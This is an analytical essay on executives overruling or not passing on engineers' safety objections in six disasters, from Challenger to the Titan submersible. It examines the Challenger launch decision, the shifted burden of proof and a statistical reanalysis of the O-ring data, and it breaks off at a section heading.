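# Executives Overruling Engineers' Safety Objections: Challenger, the 737 MAX and Other Disasters

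## What the six disasters were and who made the decisions

An override is a decision by someone with more authority to go ahead despite a technical safety objection. Large engineering organisations make such decisions all the time, and most never become public because nothing goes wrong. After a disaster, an inquiry collects the memos and questions the people involved under oath. Six of the best documented cases, which killed 405 people in total, are the losses of the space shuttles Challenger (1986) and Columbia (2003), the explosions at the Upper Big Branch coal mine and on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig (both in April 2010), the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner (2018 and 2019) and the implosion of the Titan submersible (2023).

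Overriding an engineer is not in itself misconduct. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets, argued to the end against launching Challenger. Yet he told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, that managers have every right to hear an engineer out and then decide for themselves. Engineers are sometimes wrong, and a company that stopped for every objection would rarely fly. It is harder to explain why managers rejected warnings that turned out to be right, and whether the way these organisations made decisions was the reason. The question also matters for AI companies, where a chief executive may make the final decision on whether a system is safe to release.

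### The six cases

| Case | Deaths | What failed | Who objected | Who decided | What pressed on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 28 January 1986 | 7 | Rubber O-ring seals in a joint of a booster rocket | Engineers at Morton Thiokol | Four Thiokol managers, led by a senior vice president; NASA project managers accepted their new advice | A major customer, NASA, that disputed the advice not to launch |
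| Columbia, 1 February 2003 | 7 | The left wing's heat shield, after foam struck it at launch | NASA engineers who wanted pictures of the wing in orbit | NASA's mission managers | A deadline for building the International Space Station |
| Upper Big Branch, 5 April 2010 | 29 | A methane ignition grew into a coal dust explosion | Miners worried about ventilation; federal inspectors | Massey Energy's managers, up to the chief executive | Coal production targets |
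| Deepwater Horizon, 20 April 2010 | 11 | Cement at the bottom of the well, then the blowout preventer | An engineer at the cement contractor, Halliburton; some BP staff | BP managers and engineers, ashore and on the rig | A well behind schedule and over budget |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019 | 346 | Flight-control software that pushed the nose down on false readings from one sensor | Boeing engineers, one of them with delegated powers from the regulator | Boeing managers and engineers; the regulator approved the aircraft | Competition from Airbus; cost and schedule |
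| Titan, 18 June 2023 | 5 | The carbon-fibre hull | OceanGate's director of marine operations, a director of engineering and outside experts | OceanGate's chief executive | Shortage of money; customers who had paid in advance |

The last column lists production pressure, meaning pressure from schedule, cost, customers or rivals to keep going. Every case has some, but so does nearly every project that ends well, so its presence is weak evidence of what caused these disasters.

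The cases differ more than the column of objectors suggests, and only Challenger and Titan come close to a superior simply overruling an expert. Before the Challenger launch decision, Thiokol's engineers gave NASA a specific written recommendation not to launch with the seals colder than 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The Columbia engineers in 2003 were asking for information about a shuttle already in orbit, and they did not yet know how badly the foam had damaged it. At Upper Big Branch, there was no single warning for anyone to reject. *US Labor Departments MSHA cites corporate culture as root cause*, the US Department of Labor's December 2011 announcement of its mine safety agency's findings, described a mine that continually broke the law. The agency issued 369 citations and orders and tied 12 of them to the cause of the explosion.

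### How an objection should travel

NASA's shuttle programme had an elaborate process for bringing problems to the people who could stop a launch. At Level IV, the lowest, each contractor certified in writing that its hardware was ready to fly. Formal certification is meant to make a named person answerable for the claim. NASA's own project managers reviewed the contractors' work at Level III. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, was above them at Level II. The last stage, at Level I, was a flight readiness review about two weeks before launch, chaired by Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight. Forty-eight hours before launch, a Mission Management Team took over, and it met a day before launch to resolve any open issues. NASA's senior managers encouraged people to report new concerns throughout the final two weeks.

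Escalation means passing a concern up this ladder to people with the power to act on it. The go/no-go decision, made at the top of the ladder at a set point, is whether to proceed with a launch, dive, flight or release. A person has final authority over that decision if nobody else in the organisation can reverse or block it.

The rules can also allow a safety problem to bypass senior managers. A waiver is formal permission to proceed with a project that does not meet a safety requirement. In July 1985, after an O-ring seal had failed on one shuttle flight and its backup had eroded, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying with the problem unresolved. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew of the constraint or the waivers. NASA had followed its procedure,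 but the Commission found that nothing in the system required all levels of management to consider launch constraints and waivers. The seal problem did not appear in the programme's log of flight anomalies either, because the booster project had decided that O-ring erosion was not an anomaly. The readiness paperwork for Challenger's last flight was several inches thick but did not mention the problem.

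Other industries have their own channels for raising safety concerns. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some Boeing employees to check designs on its behalf, so a concern can in principle reach the regulator from inside the company. In coal mines, examiners record hazards in an official examination book. According to the US Department of Labor, Massey also kept an internal production and maintenance book, where it recorded hazards that it left out of the official one.

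How much influence an objection has depends partly on whether those who want to proceed must show that it is safe or those who object must show that it is not. It also depends on whether anyone outside the project can refuse permission. A technical authority is a person or office outside the project's chain of command whose consent the project needs before it departs from a technical requirement. Stop-work authority is broader and is held lower in the organization. It gives an employee the formal right to halt an operation that seems unsafe.

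A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not. Managers can take it as a warning or as evidence that the design can tolerate the problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger launch, coined "normalization of deviance" to describe people gradually coming to accept a known fault as normal because it has not yet caused a disaster. Amoral calculation means knowingly accepting harm or breaking rules because the expected gain is larger than the expected penalty. People who have studied these disasters disagree about how often it explains the decisions.

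### Four things people call overruling

In the simplest kind of overruling, someone openly reverses a recommendation. On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol advised NASA by teleconference not to launch Challenger. NASA's managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's staff left the call for half an hour, and four of the company's managers decided in favour of launching. A Thiokol vice president then signed the new recommendation and faxed it to NASA. BP also openly overruled a recommendation when it chose to fit fewer centralizers (devices that hold the steel pipe in the middle of the hole) than Halliburton's engineer had advised.

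In July 2021, OceanGate's submersible Titan was near the wreck of the Titanic when the motors that release its drop weights malfunctioned, according to the US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025). The mission director, who had the power to make such decisions under OceanGate's safety manual, repeatedly gave instructions to jettison the whole weight tray so that Titan could rise. Stockton Rush, the chief executive, refused because the company had no spare tray. He proposed that Titan sit on the sea floor for up to 24 hours, until corroding metal links released the emergency weights. The crew eventually managed to shed weights without losing the tray.

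When managers fail to pass an objection up, the people at the top do not know that there is anything to decide, whereas an open reversal at least leaves everyone aware of the disagreement. During the Challenger countdown, Judson Lovingood, a deputy project manager at Marshall, suggested alerting Aldrich to Thiokol's concern. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided against it, as he later confirmed to the Commission. Mulloy spoke to Aldrich at about 11:30 that night, after the teleconference, about whether ships could recover the spent boosters in heavy seas, but did not mention the seals. In testimony, Mulloy still maintained that the seals were a matter for the project level, which had resolved it. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the Commission, was unimpressed. He said that after a two-hour argument over whether an airliner's wing would fall off, one would at least mention it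 to the pilot.

Something similar happened at Boeing with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the software at the centre of both 737 MAX crashes. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA raised concerns inside the company in 2016, including what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data. Both problems contributed to the crashes. Colleagues dismissed some of the concerns or did not investigate them thoroughly, and the employee did not relay them to the FAA. In the Columbia case, too, a manager cancelled the request for pictures of the wing without hearing the engineers' case for it.

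Managers can also set goals that rule out an objection in advance. Boeing was under heavy financial pressure to match Airbus's new A320neo, and wanted to limit both the FAA's scrutiny of the 737 MAX and the extra training its pilots would need. To do this, it planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, speed trim, according to an internal email from June 2013. Even where no warning is rejected, an engineer who later wants pilots to know more about MCAS has to argue against the commercial case for the aircraft, which is a much larger argument than one about a sensor. Massey is a cruder example. The US Department of Labor concluded that the company enforced a culture that valued production over safety, with practices calculated to let it mine in violation of the law.

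Finally, a company can punish the person who objects. In January 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations sent Rush and other directors an inspection report on Titan's first hull. It recorded "very visible signs of delamination and porosity" (layers coming apart and small voids in the carbon fibre). Rush discussed the director's doubts with him on 19 January, and the company fired him on 23 January, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025). OceanGate withdrew that hull after finding a crack in 2019 and built another, which was the one that imploded. The company also fired the director of engineering, who had refused to approve the 2019 Titanic expedition, and in 2022 it sent home a contractor who had raised several safety concerns. The US Coast Guard counted the firings, and the threat of more,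 among the direct causes of the disaster, because they discouraged others from speaking. Massey also intimidated its miners. Such punishment distorts the record as well as the decision, because frightened employees raise fewer objections, which leaves fewer overrides for anyone to find later.

Most of the cases mix these four, and the Challenger launch depended on at least two. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's advice but would not recommend a launch over the contractor's objection, so the launch would probably have been delayed if Thiokol had not reversed its position. If Reinartz or Mulloy had told Aldrich about the argument, the launch might not have gone ahead even after the reversal.

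### How rarely the chief executive decided

At most two of the six disasters fit the popular story, in which engineers warn their boss and the boss dismisses the warning.

The most senior person at Thiokol's end of the teleconference was Jerald Mason, the senior vice president in charge of its Utah operations. He made the decision with three vice presidents, one of whom was the head of engineering. The Commission's chairman asked four NASA officials whether they had known of Thiokol's objection before the launch: Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center. All four said they had not, and the launch director added that with that information "we wouldn't have launched". Officials have every reason to say this after a disaster, so their word alone would not count for much, but the Commission also judged it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched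 had they known all the facts. Nobody had told the officials with final authority over the launch what Thiokol's engineers thought, so those officials did not override the engineers.

At Columbia, too, mission managers made the decisions about the wing, not the head of NASA. On the Deepwater Horizon, BP's engineers and managers on land, its supervisors on the rig and its contractors each made some of the decisions over many days.

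Boeing's case is the hardest of the six to describe as executives overruling engineers, because some of the engineers were mistaken and some of the overruling happened at the FAA. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, who wrote the committee's report, blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency from its management, and weak oversight by the FAA. The 737 MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. The committee also found that FAA managers had at times overruled the agency's own technical experts at Boeing's request.

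At Massey and OceanGate, by contrast, the chief executive was closely involved in operations. Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, received production reports from Upper Big Branch every half hour. In 2015 a federal jury convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards. At OceanGate, Rush was co-founder, chief executive, secretary of the board, chief pilot and primary investor. Several employees also regarded him as the safety officer, a post described in the company's manual, but investigators could not find anyone who held it. The US Coast Guard concluded that Rush made all the final decisions about Titan's operations without adequate checks from the board, the staff or any outside body. He was piloting Titan on 18 June 2023 and died with the four others aboard.

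## How the Challenger engineers were made to prove that launching was unsafe

Nobody had Rush's kind of power over the Challenger launch. About 30 people joined the teleconference on the evening of 27 January 1986. Thiokol advised against launching, then reversed its advice a little over two hours later, though nobody had run a new test in between.

Nobody recorded the call. Most of what we know comes from testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, some of it from people who could expect blame. Boisjoly wrote notes the same night. Mason told the Commission's hearing of 25 February 1986 that Thiokol had pieced together its own chronology by talking to everyone involved. The witnesses disagree mainly about how to interpret the events, most of which they describe the same way.

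### The engineers' case for 53 degrees

Early that afternoon, soon after crosswinds had stopped the day's launch, a manager at NASA's Marshall center asked a Thiokol manager whether the company had concerns about the cold forecast for the next morning, according to the Commission's chronology. The question reached Thiokol's plant in Utah, where Robert Ebeling, who managed the final assembly of the motors, called a meeting of engineers. They had heard that the temperature might fall to 18°F overnight. Ebeling recalled that his colleagues were adamant about their concerns, because "we were way below our data base".

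Ebeling telephoned Allan McDonald, the director of Thiokol's booster motor project, who was at Kennedy Space Center for the launch. McDonald obtained a forecast of 26°F for the planned launch time of 9:38 a.m. He then asked for the lowest temperature at which the engineers would launch, with their reasons. He also wanted Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to be involved, and told Ebeling that this should be an engineering decision, not a program management one.

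After a short call at 5:45 p.m., Lovingood thought Thiokol wanted a delay, while Reinartz thought it had only raised some questions. They arranged a longer call for that evening, which gave the engineers a couple of hours to prepare. Many of their charts were handwritten, and the last ones reached Florida after the discussion had begun.

The engineers worried that cold would make the O-rings seal too slowly. Each joint between the booster's segments had two O-rings, a primary and a backup. At ignition, hot gas pushed the primary ring across its groove and into the gap between the metal parts. The ring had about 0.16 seconds to get there before rising pressure bent the joint and widened the gap. It had to cross the groove because the leak check before launch left it on the wrong side. Cold would stiffen both the rubber and the grease around it, which Boisjoly compared to shoving a brick into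 a crack instead of a sponge. If the ring arrived late, the gas would erode it before it had sealed the gap.

Boisjoly could not say how much the cold would delay the seal. The coldest earlier flight, at 53°F, had left jet-black soot between the rings, but one at 75°F had left some soot too, and NASA's managers took this as a sign that temperature was not the cause. When someone on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to do so. At the 25 February hearing he explained that he and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, had been trying since October to get more measurements of how quickly cold rubber springs back. Broken machines and competing priorities had held up the work. Thiokol had failed to produce the evidence its engineers now needed, and the lack of it counted against them.

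Lund based his 53°F limit on staying within NASA's experience, so he did not need to know the exact temperature at which launching became dangerous. Thiokol expected the O-rings to be at about 29°F.

### "Next April"

Mulloy, the booster project manager, disagreed with Lund's reading of the data. He thought the evidence did not link the damage to temperature and that the backup ring would hold if the primary failed. He also objected that Thiokol was proposing a launch rule about joint temperature on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one.

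Witnesses remembered Mulloy asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Mulloy told the Commission that the quotation was out of context and he had met nobody outside Kennedy who had heard it. He accepted that he might have used some of those words, but said his fuller point was that with a limit of 53°F, "we may not be able to launch until next April". Mason did not deny hearing the remark in Utah when Commission staff asked him about it, and said that such comments had made little difference to him.

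Mulloy's complaint makes more sense as an objection to a permanent rule than to one delay. A standing limit of 53°F would have disrupted winter launches from Florida. It would also have hurt NASA's plan to fly from Vandenberg in California, where, as McDonald recalled at the February hearing, early mornings are often that cold. Delaying this one launch would have been far less disruptive, and nobody at Thiokol was asking NASA to wait until April. Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy said during the call that morning temperatures would be back in the fifties by about Thursday, two days after the planned launch. McDonald suggested launching late on Tuesday afternoon, at around 48 to 50°F, but learned that NASA had already considered and rejected that time because of visibility or weather at an emergency landing site across the Atlantic.

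Reinartz objected for a different reason. He believed the motor was qualified for temperatures from 40 to 90°F, which made a limit of 53°F look arbitrary. McDonald argued with Mulloy about this while Thiokol's staff in Utah were off the line. Mulloy said the 40-degree limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which would be 55°F. McDonald thought this was absurd, because such a huge mass of fuel would barely cool even after hours of extreme cold. He could see why NASA might dispute 53°F, but not why it would accept anything below 40°F. The shuttle as a whole also had a minimum temperature limit of 31°F, which McDonald discovered only later. The forecast he had passed on that afternoon was below 31°F, so the managers could have justified waiting under an existing rule.

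Marshall's reaction unsettled Lund. When Hardy said he was appalled, Lund started to wonder what he had missed. Joseph Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president who gave Mulloy formal recommendations, at first refused to recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. Then he asked for five minutes to talk it over in private.

### Half an hour off the line

The five-minute break lasted thirty minutes. Mason told the Commission that the main reason for it was a comment by McDonald, not NASA's irritation. McDonald had said that the backup ring was already in position to seal, which Mason and Hardy took as a point in favour of launching. He had meant that cold would harm both rings, and the primary one more. Even Boisjoly, who knew the joint as well as anyone, was briefly confused about which side McDonald was on.

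According to Boisjoly, Mason opened the private discussion by saying that a management decision was necessary. Thompson put a pad of paper in front of the managers and sketched the joint again, but gave up when he saw that he was not getting through to them. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot from the two flights, then gave up as well.

The managers argued that a slow ring could suffer about three times as much damage as the worst erosion in the flights they were comparing and still work, and that if it failed, the backup was in place. The worst erosion was 0.038 inches, and Thiokol had found that O-rings still sealed with pieces up to 0.125 inches deep cut out of them. But the rings in those tests were not in a moving joint, and Boisjoly was worried about a ring that moved too slowly as the joint opened. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that NASA's list of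 critical parts did not allow anyone to count on the backup. Mason replied that the managers knew why the joint was on the list, and believed that the backup would work for the first fraction of a second.

Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason later explained that nobody could calculate how fast the ring would move, so the decision needed judgment. William Rogers, who chaired the Commission, asked whether the request was pressure on a subordinate to change his mind. Mason said he hoped not, but that "it could be interpreted that way".

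Only the four managers took part in the final poll. Mason said he already knew the engineers would not be unanimous. When Rogers pressed him on which engineers had changed their minds, he named two he had felt were supportive, but conceded that nobody had announced a change of mind. Boisjoly testified that nobody in the room had spoken in favour of launching. In a later account, the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, he recalled that apart from himself and Thompson, only Ebeling and one other engineer had spoken, and then only a few sentences. He accused Mason of talking to some of the silent engineers after the disaster and interpreting what they said as support. Some of them may well have agreed with Mason, but he could have found out that night by asking them.

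Kilminster went back on the line and recommended the launch. In his fax, which Mulloy read out at the Commission's hearing of 14 February 1986, he accepted that the O-rings would be colder and harder than on any earlier flight, that they would take longer to seat and that more gas might get past the primary ring. But he called the temperature data "not conclusive" and recommended launching on the grounds that these boosters would not differ significantly from those on the 53-degree flight. McDonald had asked that afternoon for a minimum temperature, but the fax did not give one, and by midnight Thiokol had abandoned the only limit it had. When a member of the Commission asked Mason whether one degree colder would have mattered, Mason said that the managers had looked at one specific case and had not looked for a threshold.

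### How the disagreement disappeared

Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody answered. NASA could not tell from the silence how many of Thiokol's engineers still objected, because the line had been on mute throughout the argument in Utah. Boisjoly accepted that managers had the right to decide, and felt he had already done everything he could.

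McDonald kept objecting to the launch. He had refused to sign the recommendation, which he thought would normally have been his job as Thiokol's senior representative at the launch, and Kilminster signed instead. At Kennedy, he told the NASA managers that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why they had launched outside the motor's qualified range. After the call, he said that he would cancel the launch for three reasons: the O-rings, ice on the launch pad and heavy seas where ships were supposed to recover the boosters. The managers told him that these were not his problems, but that they would pass his concerns on in an advisory capacity. He assumed that this included his concern about the O-rings, and could hardly believe it when he learned that Aldrich and Moore had never heard about it.

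Thiokol's reversal made it easier for Marshall's managers not to raise the engineers' objection with Aldrich or Moore. At about 5 a.m., Mulloy and Reinartz told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that they had resolved it, and they showed him the signed fax. Lucas told the Commission that he had understood Thiokol and Marshall to be unanimous, and so saw no issue to pass on. He knew that some people at Thiokol had initially opposed launching below 53°F, but the fax made it look as though the experts had settled that disagreement.

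Lucas and four other Marshall officials told reporters that the decision process was a good one, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers*. A NASA official quoted on The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour argued that preparing a launch involves hundreds of decisions a day and that they cannot all go to the top. Most of them cannot, but Mason could not remember any earlier case of Thiokol advising against a launch that NASA wanted to make, so telling Aldrich about such cases would have added little to his work.

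### The veto Thiokol did not use

Hardy would not go against the contractor, so Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its recommendation not to launch. Lovingood had already told Reinartz, at about 6:30 p.m., that they should not launch if Thiokol persisted. The company therefore had a veto in practice that evening, though no one cited a rule that gave it a formal one. When Rogers asked Mason whether he had realised that he and his colleagues were in effect making the decision to launch, Mason said yes.

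The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". Some circumstantial evidence supports this. McDonald had spent part of the previous week at Marshall negotiating another contract, and Mason said that Thiokol took pride in having supported every launch so far. But Mason denied that commercial pressure had swayed him. He testified at the February hearing that cost had no bearing on the decision, that nobody in the private discussion had talked about the schedule, and that NASA's pressure was within the range he normally dealt with. He also suggested to Commission staff that remarks like Hardy's probably upset junior engineers more than managers, who were used to them.

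Mason had an obvious interest in saying so, and the Commission was inferring a motive it could not observe. I would not put much weight on either account. Lund gave another explanation, which could be true even if nobody was thinking about contracts.

### How the burden of proof changed sides

The burden of proof normally fell on those who wanted to fly. Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to Marshall, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He and his colleagues could not find a way to prove that the motor would not work. Lund said "the roles kind of switched", and thought he should have noticed what was happening.

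Boisjoly had the same impression. He quoted a colleague as saying that the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was not safe, the reverse of what a readiness review usually demanded. McDonald had defended Thiokol's hardware at many such reviews, where he had to show that it was safe to fly despite even tiny defects. This time, he said, "we had to prove it wasn't, and that is a big difference". These accounts are not fully independent, because McDonald credited the astronaut Robert Crippen with having already put it this way, and the witnesses had had a month to talk to one another. But Lund's account counted against him, since he had changed his position.

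Hardy remembered the evening differently. He called the discussion professional and full, with penetrating questions like those he had heard at many earlier reviews. Mason, too, said NASA always tested whatever position Thiokol took. They may both have been right, which would explain how the burden of proof could shift without anyone deciding to shift it. Marshall's reviewers habitually attacked the contractor's position, which made it harder to launch when the contractor said it was ready. That night Thiokol was arguing against launching, so the same kind of questioning made it harder to stop the launch. Thompson said he admired how careful and conservative Marshall's people had been over the years, and that their reaction that night had astonished him. The Commission thought NASA made a similar demand of Rockwell, the orbiter's builder, over ice on the pad the next morning.

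The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that the engineers could never have met this demand. They could not have proved that cold seals would fail, because five of the six joints of this type on Challenger's two boosters held. Feynman suggested that the engineers instead had reason to believe the probability of failure had risen to an intolerable level, and Boisjoly agreed.

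Asking whether "the seal" would fail is misleading because there were six seals. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a one in six chance of failing, independently of the others. Any particular seal would probably hold, but the chance of at least one failing would be 1 − (5/6)^6, or about 67%.

### How much risk is worth taking to avoid a delay

Suppose that C is the loss from waiting, L is the loss from a disaster, and p is the added chance of disaster from going now instead of waiting. Going now avoids C but adds an expected loss of p × L, so it is worthwhile only if p × L is less than C, or p is less than C/L. This assumes that waiting would remove the added risk and that we can measure deaths and delays on the same scale. The more weight someone gives to the deaths, the larger L becomes and the less risk they should accept.

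In this invented example, waiting costs $1 million and a disaster costs $1 billion, so C/L is 0.1%. The table shows what happens at different values of p when those who want to launch must show that the risk is below the threshold, and when those who object must show that disaster is nearly certain.

| Added chance of disaster (p) | Expected loss from going now | "Prove it is safe" | "Prove it will fail" |
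|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $100,000 | Launch | Launch |
| 1% | $10 million | Wait | Launch |
| 20% | $200 million | Wait | Launch |
| 99% | $990 million | Wait | Wait |

If the chance of failure is 1%, the expected loss from launching is ten times the loss from waiting, and at 20% it is two hundred times. But an engineer who has to prove that the rocket will fail loses the argument in both cases. When the chance is between 0.1% and near certainty, whichever side bears the burden of proof loses. Most real disagreements about safety fall in that range, because people rarely argue for long about dangers that are negligible or certain.

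Nobody on the call knew p, but that was not a reason to launch. Suppose a manager is 90% sure that cold makes no difference, and thinks that if it does, it adds a 5% chance of disaster. The added chance is then 10% of 5%, or 0.5%. That is five times the threshold in the example, even though the manager thinks the engineers are probably wrong. With so much at stake, inconclusive evidence of danger can be a good reason to wait.

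Mason said that because the data were inconclusive, the managers had assumed that cold would do some harm and asked whether the joint could tolerate it. That was a sensible question, but they needed to be extremely confident in the answer to justify launching, and Mason told the Commission that they did not have enough information to quantify the effect of the cold.

The real values of C and L are unknown, but the testimony gives a hint about C. In the late-night call about the recovery ships, Mulloy told Aldrich that NASA would probably lose the boosters' parachutes and some other hardware. McDonald, who overheard part of the call, remembered Mulloy valuing this equipment at close to a million dollars. Aldrich decided to go ahead, so he was apparently willing to lose about that much to stay on schedule. Avoiding a delay may have been worth more than that to NASA, but the cost of waiting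 was still small compared with the loss of a shuttle and its crew. When General Kutyna asked Mason why they could not have waited a day, Mason replied that they would not have gained any more information. "You would have gained temperature," Kutyna said, and Mason admitted this was true.

### Would "prove it is safe" ground everything?

A manager who took "prove it is safe" literally would never launch anything. When a member of the Commission suggested to Mason that NASA's launch decisions were supposed to rest on certainties, Mason answered, correctly, that there is always some uncertainty and that it is "a question of degree". Much of McDonald's job was explaining why imperfect hardware was good enough to fly, and the boosters had many parts with no backup. Even Lund's limit of 53°F would have failed a strict test. Feynman told Mason that he doubted it was acceptable, given the O-ring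 damage on the flight that had set it.

The standard of proof should depend on the stakes. If a failure would only ruin a cheap test and waiting would be expensive, C/L might be 20%, and it would be reasonable to ask an objector for strong evidence. If a failure would kill the crew and waiting would take two days, C/L is tiny, and those who want to go ahead should have to show that p, though not necessarily zero, is small enough for the time saved to justify the risk.

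The burden of proof should also depend on how far the launch would go beyond what anyone has tested. Within the tested range, earlier flights are at least some evidence that the chance of failure is small, although a risky design can also survive several flights by luck. Outside that range, they are much weaker evidence. Neil Armstrong, the Commission's vice chairman and a former test pilot, said that aircraft engineers usually extend their limits by flying, studying the results and then going a little further. He asked Mason whether Thiokol had tried to establish how far beyond its experience it could safely go. Mason said that the work was under way, but "We didn't have the data". Thiokol went from 53°F to 29°F in a single step. Kilminster had told the hearing on 14 February that the company had never tested the joint below 47°F.

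## What the O-ring data showed and how managers estimated the risk

Kilminster's fax called the temperature data "not conclusive", which was defensible given the data Thiokol was looking at that night. The full flight history linked O-ring damage to cold much more clearly, but nobody on the call had compiled it.

### What Thiokol had that night

Thiokol sent NASA thirteen charts, which gave O-ring temperatures for only two of the 24 earlier shuttle flights, 51-C (53°F) and 61-A (75°F). On both flights, hot gas had got past the primary ring in a field joint, one of the six booster joints that crews put together at the launch site. Boisjoly thought the comparison showed that cold made the leak worse. According to Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002), the soot on 51-C was black and covered arcs of 80 and 110 degrees in two joints, while on 61-A it was light grey and covered an arc of 30 to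 40 degrees. Two flights may be too few to show a trend.

Thompson had tested the rubber itself in early 1985. He squeezed an O-ring between two metal plates, then pulled them apart at roughly the speed the joint opened in flight. At 100°F the ring kept touching both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, longer than the fraction of a second it had to recover in a real launch. At 50°F it had still not recovered when the test ended after ten minutes.

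Taken literally, this meant that the seals should leak on warm days too, yet most warm flights came back with clean field joints. The test plates did not reproduce the gas pressure that helps push the ring into place in a real motor. Thiokol had also fired four motors on the ground with the rings at about 47 to 50°F, and the rings had held. The bench test was good evidence that cold slowed the rubber down, but it could not show how dangerous a launch at 29°F would be.

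### Adding the undamaged flights

*An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the 1986 report by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, lists the joint temperature and any seal damage for each flight. Seven flights had field-joint damage, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. These seven alone give little sign that temperature mattered, because they cover almost the whole range of joint temperatures and the warmest had more damage than most.

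Comparing damaged and undamaged flights shows that damage was more common at low temperatures. Excluding one flight whose boosters were lost at sea, sixteen flights had no field-joint damage, and all of them launched at 66°F or above. Field joints were damaged on all four flights launched at 63°F or below, but on only three of the nineteen warmer ones. (The Commission wrote three of twenty, which counts the lost boosters as undamaged.) If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 0.4% chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones. This figure makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is, because the Commission chose the dividing temperature after the accident.

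NASA and Thiokol also had a rival explanation for the damage, based on how the seals were tested. Before each launch, technicians checked the seals by pumping air between the two rings, and from the tenth flight onwards they used a higher pressure in the field joints. The air could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings, letting hot gas through. All four cold flights came after this change, but so did eleven warmer flights, only two of which had damage in a field joint. The higher pressure therefore cannot by itself explain the difference between the cold and warmer flights.

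The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley opened their 1989 reanalysis, *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, with a plot of the seven damaged flights. They said the plot had played an important role in the teleconference, which is hard to reconcile with the thirteen charts, since those gave temperatures for only two of the seven flights. Cherry reprints their introduction in *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo handout, and asks whether people would have read even that plot correctly if flight 61-A had had one damaged ring instead of two.

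### From temperature to the chance of disaster

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how the probability of an event changes with a variable such as temperature. Logistic regression fits a straight line to the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. This keeps the estimated probabilities between zero and one, whereas a straight line fitted directly to probabilities would eventually leave that range.

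The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, part of a review of NASA's risk methods after the accident, works through a similar model using the same flights. At the leak-check pressure used for Challenger, its equation is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t

Here t is the joint temperature in °F and p is the chance that hot gas erodes the primary ring in any one field joint. The model uses the values that make the actual record of eroded and intact rings most probable, which is why the undamaged flights matter so much: they hold the curve down at the warm end. The odds of erosion roughly double with every four degrees of cold. Putting different temperatures into the equation gives these results:

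| Joint temperature | Chance of erosion in each joint | Expected number of eroded rings out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 75°F | 1% | 0.1 |
| 65°F | 6% | 0.4 |
| 53°F | 33% | 2.0 |
| 31°F | 95% | 5.7 |

The result for 53°F matches the two eroded rings on 51-C, but data from that flight were used to fit the curve. The result for 31°F, the Commission's figure for Challenger, is much less certain. Earlier flights launched at 53 to 81°F, so the estimate extends the curve 22 degrees below a range only 28 degrees wide. The National Academies gave a 90% interval of 50% to 100% for the chance of erosion, and even this assumes that the curve keeps the same shape in the cold. The model also leaves out the soot on 61-A, NASA's main counterexample, because the gas did not erode that flight's field-joint rings.

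After a primary ring eroded, several more things had to go wrong before a joint failed. Gas had got past eroded primary rings about 29% of the time, and in two of seven such cases it had also eroded the backup ring. Multiplying these rates by the 95% chance of primary-ring erosion gives each joint about an 8% chance of backup-ring erosion. Nobody could estimate from experience how often an eroded backup ring would fail, because none ever had. If the chance is one in four, the National Academies' 90% interval for the probability of at least one of the six joints failing runs from 1% to about 12%.

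Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. By these estimates, waiting for a 60°F day would have reduced the risk by about 11 percentage points. The exact figures are unreliable, but the decision to wait did not depend on them, because even a tenth of that reduction would be well above the 0.1% threshold in the earlier example.

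### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

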